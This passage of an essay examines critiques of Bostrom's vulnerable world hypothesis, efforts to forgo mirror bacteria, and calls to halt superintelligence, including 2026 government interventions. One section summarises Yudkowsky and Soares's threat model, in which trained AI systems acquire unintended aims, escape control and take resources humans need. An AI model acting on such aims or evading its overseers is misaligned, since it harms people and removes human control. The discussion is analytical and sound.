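Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the danger was growing. Many people in the technology industry said that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but he had never seen a data series showing this. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by theoretical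 deadliness per dollar and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equal. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

Recent killings fit this view fairly well. In 2015 an airline co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane, killing 149 other people. In 2003 a man killed 192 people with one of the oldest weapons, fire, when he set an underground train alight in Daegu, South Korea.

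But Bostrom's hypothesis is about sudden jumps, and past trends are a poor guide to them. The heaviest bombs of the Second World War weighed about ten tons, while the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of some 15,000 tons of TNT. Nobody could have predicted that increase from a chart of earlier bombs. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off.

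Nielsen also imagines a planet where the air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet may not work as described. It still illustrates how a society could be in great danger without any warning in its history.

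Anderson raised a related doubt at TED, suggesting that if nuclear explosions were easy to start, they would already have happened naturally and life on Earth would not have evolved. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance.

Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He warned that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules based on extreme examples tend to work poorly in ordinary life. People can imagine an unlikely disaster that only a powerful government could prevent, but also one that only a powerful government could cause, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. He thought governments handled extreme scenarios especially badly, and gave nanotechnology as an example. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government because they were well known. Hanson replied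 that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look for new drawbacks too.

### Surveillance that makes enemies

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković later argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom paid too little attention to why people come to want mass destruction. He thinks totalitarianism produces many such people, both among believers who learn to glorify death and among victims who come to despise humanity. If so, a government that gradually increases surveillance could create the attackers it is trying to catch, which would give it a reason to increase surveillance further.

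He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Years later she picks up a message from another planet warning humans not to answer, but she answers and invites the aliens to invade.

A novel is weak evidence, and the evidence in this one is mixed. Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism, as Ćirković acknowledges. Real cases are mixed too. Kaczynski and the members of Aum Shinrikyo lived in democracies.

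Even if surveillance does increase the number of attackers, how much this matters depends on how good the surveillance is. The number of attackers who get through is the number who try, multiplied by the share the police miss. Suppose better surveillance raises the share caught from 50 to 75 per cent. The share missed falls by half, so the surveillance makes things worse if it more than doubles the number of attackers. If the share caught rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the gain.

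The objection is therefore much stronger against partial surveillance than against Bostrom's nearly perfect system. But governments would have to go through partial surveillance to reach that system, so the objection is still a difficulty for anyone who wants to build it.

Ćirković wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and try to win back people those movements have radicalised. By Bostrom's estimate, even halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Ćirković accepts that his remedy may only buy time, and presents it as an addition to Bostrom's policies. He also defends Bostrom against two other critics, Hobson and Corry, who he says misunderstood the paper. On his reading, Bostrom would increase the danger of totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

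Ćirković also objects that invention is not a blind draw. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Bostrom had already amended his metaphor so that the balls have textures that hint at their colour and some are linked with elastic, so they differ mainly over how much such a map could show.

### States as the likeliest culprits

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technological progress, doubted that a world government would protect anyone. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, wrote for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He set aside the value of liberty and asked only whether Bostrom's remedy would make catastrophe less likely. His reasons for thinking it would not were roughly these:

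- A government that must prevent every attack must first stay in power. It would therefore treat dissent as a danger, look for scapegoats and suppress even harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals.
- It would want better weapons and better AI than anyone else, so it would develop some of the technologies most likely to be black balls.
- A religious, ethnic or business faction could capture it and use its powers for narrow ends.
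- Being able to solve a problem does not make a government want to. Most states pay harmful subsidies to farmers and fuel companies, which they could stop at any time, because small organised groups benefit.

The last point is the most original. Bostrom had written that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial, because the authority could forbid it. Tabarrok replies that such an authority might not use its power well. A defender of Bostrom could answer that subsidies do slow, scattered harm, whereas rulers would want to stop a weapon that might kill them and their families. But American and Soviet leaders faced that threat for decades and still kept tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

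Tabarrok's argument does not refute Bostrom's claim that some technologies would devastate civilization without his remedies. Bostrom never claimed that these remedies were desirable overall, and he had already warned that a world government could turn bad permanently. To refute his claim, a critic has to find another way to survive such a technology.

Tabarrok proposes faster progress. Suppose an urn contains one black ball and one white ball that makes it harmless. People who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of getting the black one first. If they draw both together, they always have the antidote. He concludes that more inventors working faster would make the world safer, as long as every black ball has an antidote.

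That is a large assumption, since Bostrom's worst cases are ones where no adequate defence exists. Even a perfect antidote does nothing until factories have made it and people have used it, while an attacker may need to use a weapon only once. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Western countries did not begin vaccinating the public until that December, after about 1.5 million recorded deaths worldwide.

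Tabarrok estimates that people may have made as many as a billion inventions so far without disaster. That record is compatible with a risk per invention so high that humanity had only an even chance of surviving the first billion, though the real risk may be far lower. If invention keeps accelerating, he calculates, people might make three billion inventions a year two centuries from now. At even odds for each billion, the chance of surviving one such year would be ½ × ½ × ½, or about 12 per cent.

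Tabarrok is more persuasive when he argues that bans can stop the wrong people. If the United States banned laser enrichment of uranium, North Korea would ignore the ban, while companies such as General Electric, which would probably have used the technology for power stations, would obey it. He does accept that modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk with little downside, and he cites limits on nuclear weapons as a success. Bostrom's immediate suggestions were similar.

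### Defence without a central authority

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or "d/acc". He wanted people to speed up the development of protective technologies, especially ones they can use without trusting a central authority. His examples included cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. The "d" can also stand for "decentralized", "democratic" or "differential", the last as in Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. Bostrom doubts that this principle is enough without stronger policing, whereas Buterin hoped that good defences would reduce the need for a powerful central authority.

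Defence of this kind can work well against disease, because filters, masks and vaccines can shrink an outbreak without stopping every infection. It would work without anyone knowing who had released the germ, so it wouldn't require watching everyone in advance. It would work much less well against easy nukes. Tabarrok suggests that people could live far apart in stronger buildings, but in 1945 Franck and colleagues had considered dispersing America's cities as the grim alternative to political agreement.

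Nielsen thinks Buterin and Bostrom both left a further problem unsolved. Markets supply too little safety because most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. A café owner who installs air filters also protects everyone her customers would have infected, but she cannot charge them for it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that harm bystanders, as a carbon tax does, and raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax". This works best for harm that officials can measure, and it is much harder to set a tax on a small chance of a disaster that has never happened.

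Nielsen does not rely on decentralised defence alone. For most of his life he had assumed what he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He came to doubt it because of "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions for causing immense destruction. He noticed that many people in technology avoid asking whether such recipes exist and act as if they don't.

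He therefore asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He is encouraged that governments have hardly tried to do this. Most surveillance agencies work with little outside oversight and no competition, so even simple reforms might prevent many abuses.

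Nielsen also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the average citizen, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, as he notes, Apple does not have the power of life and death over its customers. It also has competitors, and courts can punish it. An agency that had to stop every attacker would need the power to seize people, and under Bostrom's version people would have no other country to move to.

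By December 2024 Nielsen (2024) considered the way civilization develops alongside science and technology to be the central problem of the century.

### A fragile world

In "The fragile world hypothesis", published in the journal *Futures* in 2020, the catastrophic risk researcher David Manheim described a kind of vulnerable world in which danger builds up gradually from many useful technologies rather than a single invention. As societies become more complex, their systems may depend on each other so closely that an ordinary failure spreads. He argued that people pay too much attention to disasters with one obvious cause because these are easy to picture.

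Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen without anybody noticing. Suppose each failure causes, on average, *m* further failures. If *m* is less than one, a single failure leads to a total of 1/(1 − *m*) failures. That total is two when *m* is 0.5, ten when *m* is 0.9, and a hundred when *m* is 0.99. Once *m* reaches one, nothing in the system limits the damage. Companies that save money by cutting spare stock and backup suppliers may raise *m* a little each year, and the system will seem to work normally until something fails.

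If Manheim is right, the Panopticon would be nearly useless against this danger, because no one would be plotting to cause it. Spare capacity, stockpiles and local backups would help more. Global governance could help by requiring such reserves, or hurt by making every country depend on the same institution.

The COVID-19 pandemic partly tested the world economy's resilience by closing factories, borders and schools around the world and causing shortages of goods from masks to computer chips. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and recovered the following year. This is good evidence that the world economy was not close to collapse. But power stations and communications kept working, so the pandemic is weaker evidence of how the economy would withstand a failure that began in those systems.

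### What changed since Joy

Several of these objections would have been familiar to Joy.

| Objection | Made against Joy | Made against Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative | Brown and Duguid | Hanson |
| Defences can keep up | Kurzweil | Tabarrok, Buterin |
| Limits bind responsible people and miss the rest | Max More, McGinnis | Tabarrok |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny | Max More | Tabarrok, Ćirković |
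| Surveillance creates attackers | Not a main objection | Ćirković |
| Interdependence is the greater danger | Not a main objection | Manheim |

The argument about speculation has changed most. Joy named three technologies and gave rough dates, so critics could ask whether assemblers would work and eventually see that nobody had built one. Bostrom names no particular machine or date, which protects him from Joy's kind of mistake but makes his claim very hard to test. Nielsen observes that the claim concerns every technology people could ever develop, far more than anyone can examine.

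One of the strongest objections to Joy's argument has almost disappeared. Kurzweil asked who would tell cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. Bostrom wants most research to continue, so patients would still get their treatments, but they would have to wear the surveillance necklace like everyone else. Critics have therefore shifted their concern from what inventors would lose to what surveillance would take from everyone.

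Opinions have also changed on whether people can judge an invention in advance. Dertouzos told Joy that nobody could, while Ćirković thinks people can and must learn to. If he is right, the narrow relinquishment that Joy never managed to specify becomes more practical, and there is less need to watch everybody.

Both writers also had trouble with readers mistaking a passage for the writer's own view. Joy wished that online readers could more easily tell his words from Kaczynski's. Bostrom had invented the Panopticon himself and estimated its cost, so he had less reason to be surprised when readers thought he was advocating it.

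## Calls to forgo mirror bacteria and superintelligence, 2023–2026

Joy left open which research should stop, but in December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. Other campaigners want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which is much harder to stop because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

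### Why mirror bacteria alarm biologists

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, so a mirror bacterium would have to come from a laboratory.

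Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without provoking an adequate immune response, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, and wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first.

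Some had begun as enthusiasts. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, partly because they might manufacture long-lasting drugs. One participant, John Glass, recalled that everybody "thought this was cool" and that there was no immunologist in the room (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The agency later awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

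Chemists had warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992, but few people examined the danger closely until Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took it up. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman sought reassurance from ecologists and immunologists but got none. A growing group then tried to show that mirror cells would not be catastrophic. Glass, who had spent much of his career on synthetic cells, said he "started feeling ill" as the discussions went on. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, became the warning's first author.

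Scientists who give up their own project have an interest in finding a reason to continue, so their change of mind deserves some weight. But many of them persuaded one another, so they did not reach their conclusions independently. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early science, while charities associated with existential risk have supported much of the work to raise the alarm. That is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't show an error in the biology.

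### What the scientists asked others to give up

Adamala and colleagues wanted to prohibit research intended to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of some of the chemical ingredients.

The proposed restrictions on mirror bacteria would still let researchers make individual mirror molecules, some of which are useful as medicines. Institut Pasteur, the French research institute, notes that two drugs containing mirror amino acids, degarelix and difelikefalin, are already on sale. The restrictions would also allow most work on ordinary synthetic cells, and research on defences that does not require building mirror bacteria or their key components.

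This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, but stricter in one respect. Adamala and colleagues reject even a mirror bacterium that could live only in a laboratory, a kind of safeguard the biologists at Asilomar had relied on. Such a bacterium might escape through human error or evolve, and once it existed, someone could remove its safeguards or copy the method.

They also reverse the burden of proof, as Jonas had recommended. Mirror bacteria would stay off limits unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists can gather some of that evidence safely by testing how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules. Institut Pasteur also suggests putting ordinary bacteria in a chemically made mirror environment, which would reproduce the mismatch between organism and surroundings without creating a mirror organism.

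### How funders and other scientists responded

The warning led to a series of meetings. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. That June, nearly a hundred experts held workshops in Paris. According to the Institut Pasteur, they agreed that mirror organisms should not be created and that funders could help by refusing to pay for the work. Others met in Manchester and Tokyo, and organisers planned another event in Singapore for autumn 2026.

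The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar decision in November 2025. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but it has no power to impose one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium, since he considered a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life "a simple ask". Five months later, the new American policy on dangerous research included mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding.

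The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, argued that mirror organisms were too distant a prospect to justify restricting basic research. His group had taken nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group had been working since 2016 on a highly simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and was still years from succeeding. Nobody could yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living things.

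Zhu proposed treating the construction of an ordinary cell as a checkpoint. He thought governments would still have time after that to write rules before anyone could build a mirror cell, and that they would know more by then. His plan usefully ties restrictions to a visible event, but it works only if governments can act in the time between the two achievements. Bostrom's account of nuclear disarmament gives little reason to assume they could.

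The danger itself is also in some doubt. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Zhu notes that some sugars on cell surfaces already vary in handedness, which might help immune systems notice a mirror bacterium. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add that animals can make antibodies against some natural substances built from mirror amino acids. But they expect other parts of the immune response to fail, and conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

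These objections are reasons to think a global disaster is less likely, but they don't show that the risk is negligible. They also give little reason to build a mirror bacterium, because the main benefit would be cheaper production of molecules that chemists can already make by other means.

### Why this case suits self-restraint

The proposal to forgo mirror bacteria avoids several of the problems that defeated earlier proposals. Its target is narrow and fairly easy to define, because a cell that copies itself is very different from a protein that does not. No industry depends on mirror bacteria. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they could be 10 to 30 years away, so few scientists are giving up a result they could publish soon. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be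 working on them.

Few groups could afford to try making mirror bacteria. James Smith, who directs a fund devoted to the issue, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Such a project would need a government or a very rich backer, so a refusal by the main funders might stop it. The expense also made it safer to publish the warning, because readers who learn that mirror bacteria are dangerous still cannot make them. Szilard, by contrast, could hardly explain the danger of fission without helping rivals.

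The advantage may shrink as methods improve. If the cost started at $1 billion and halved every three years, it would fall to about $1 million in thirty years. The geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, is less confident than most of his colleagues that there is plenty of time. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start with published work.

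Scientists have also postponed the hardest decision, whether to build a mirror ribosome. Adamala would rule it out, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build one because it could speed up the search for new drugs. Speakers at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the American government, raised the ribosome as a possible red line but said it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. So far, researchers have mostly agreed to give up something that nobody can make and hardly anyone still wants. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be a better test of their restraint, because some of them would have to give up a project they value.

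### Three calls to stop advanced AI

Campaigners against superintelligence face nearly the opposite conditions. Companies expect enormous profits, governments want military advantages, and each new model is already useful. Campaigners have made three prominent proposals, which differ in how much they would stop and who would enforce them.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
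|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | All progress towards superintelligence, including research into better methods | No fixed end | States bound by a treaty, by force if necessary |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |

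The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The signatories wanted companies to pause their largest AI experiments for six months and use that time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. They expected the work to resume afterward.

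No leading company announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company that July. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained, fairly, that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, since it gave no way to measure how powerful a system was. Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected present harms such as the exploitation of workers.

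The letter did help make the danger a respectable subject. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they would set themselves. Each company would also judge whether it had reached those limits. This exposes the promise to the unilateralist's curse, because the least worried company can carry on.

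### The case for shutting it all down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not design an AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody fully understands the result.
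2. A system that performs well in training may still have aims its makers did not intend. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners that contain no energy.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would take resources that people need to live, without having to hate anyone.
4. People would lose the conflict and would get no second attempt.

The first step is widely accepted, and it explains why companies find it hard to guarantee what their models will do. The second shows that training can go wrong, but not that it almost always will. Many AI researchers expect to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a machine too weak to escape control may fail on one strong enough to escape. This is a serious reason to doubt present methods, but it supports a substantial risk of disaster better than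 the near certainty in their title.

Their remedy depends on controlling specialised computer chips, which only a few factories can make. States would agree to gather these chips where inspectors could monitor them. The book suggests a limit as low as eight of the best 2024 chips for anyone outside the system, and a ban on research into more efficient AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, the others would have to be ready to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

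The plan revives the 1946 approach of controlling materials, with chips in place of uranium. Joy had thought that the new technologies would need no rare materials, but the most capable AI systems depend on scarce chips, which inspectors could count. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but the plan deliberately sets its limit at eight chips, which are easy to hide.

A leading chip of 2024 could do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so eight of them could do about 10²³ in a year. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to the research group Epoch AI, which would have taken eight chips about 200 years. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, after about five years of progress, the same eight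 chips could match GPT-4's performance with one year of training. A limit on chips therefore cannot last unless research on methods stops too, and that would require policing what scientists think about and publish, which was the hardest part of Joy's proposal to enforce.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition in a single sentence. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement's brevity helped people with little else in common agree, but it left governments with nothing to enforce. Superintelligence usually means a machine that surpasses people at almost every mental task, and nobody can apply that test until the machine exists. A law would need an earlier limit, probably based on computing power, and many of the signatories might disagree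 about where to set it.

The line between useful AI and superintelligence is also much less clear than the one between mirror molecules and mirror life. AI companies improve their systems gradually, and a model that helps doctors today may be developed into the one that campaigners fear, whereas a mirror protein does not gradually turn into a bacterium.

Both the book and the statement propose conditional relinquishment, in which people would give up superintelligence indefinitely but could reconsider. The statement's conditions are demanding because scientists would have to agree, from theory and tests of weaker systems, that a superintelligent machine was safe before anyone could study one. Biologists face a similar difficulty with mirror bacteria, but they can at least test the separate molecules.

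### Andreessen and the race with China

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, gave the most combative reply. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) presents technology as the main source of human welfare and lists the precautionary principle and "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He considered holding back nuclear power a catastrophic mistake and blamed it on precaution.

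His nuclear example is persuasive, because coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. The rest of the argument is Max More's, and it is much weaker if a superintelligence might kill everyone. Andreessen thought this danger was imaginary. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is a machine with no more wish to kill people than a toaster has. This misses Yudkowsky and Soares's main point, which does not depend on AI wanting to kill people.

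The same essay called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk. This is a strong argument against an American pause without China, since a six-month pause would erase a six-month lead. It is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, where the question is whether each could trust the other.

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an American official rates human extinction as a harm of 100 and Chinese dominance as a harm of 30, and believes that whoever builds a superintelligence has a probability *q* of killing everyone. Racing and winning has an expected harm of 100*q*. Under a treaty, harm comes only if China cheats and builds a superintelligence. If the chance of that is *c*, the expected harm is *c*(100*q* + 30(1 − *q*)).

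| Risk that a superintelligence kills everyone | The treaty is better if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 77% |

An official who thinks superintelligence is almost certainly safe should race to build it unless the treaty is nearly perfect, while one who thinks it is as likely as not to be fatal should accept even a treaty that is likely to be broken. This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, which favour racing, and the chance of losing the race, which favours the treaty. Still, it shows that people who agree completely about China can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

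### Models withdrawn and methods withheld in 2026

By 2026 governments had begun to intervene, though not in the way campaigners had asked. On 12 June, the American Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An executive order that summer had asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that companies now needed permission in practice.

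Lawfare's description fits better than relinquishment, because nobody gave up the technology and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. The episode weakens the claim that no one can restrain AI development, since a government used powers it already had to stop the use of two leading models. But it acted after the company had trained them, when the knowledge and software already existed. Officials can also use an informal licence for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders cannot easily check their reasons because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

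On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint by disclosing a discovery without the methods behind it. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

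This is secrecy, because the discovery had already happened and neither company promised to stop the kind of research that produced it. It is meant to gain time for a defence, as in Bostrom's differential technological development. The conditions for this are unusually good because the replacement standards already exist and users only have to adopt them.

The companies still faced Szilard's problem. They could not persuade banks and governments to hurry without revealing that the weaknesses existed, and every capable rival now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so a third may well do so, and it might publish, as Joliot did in 1939. Large organisations often take years to replace their cryptography, and some older devices cannot be updated.
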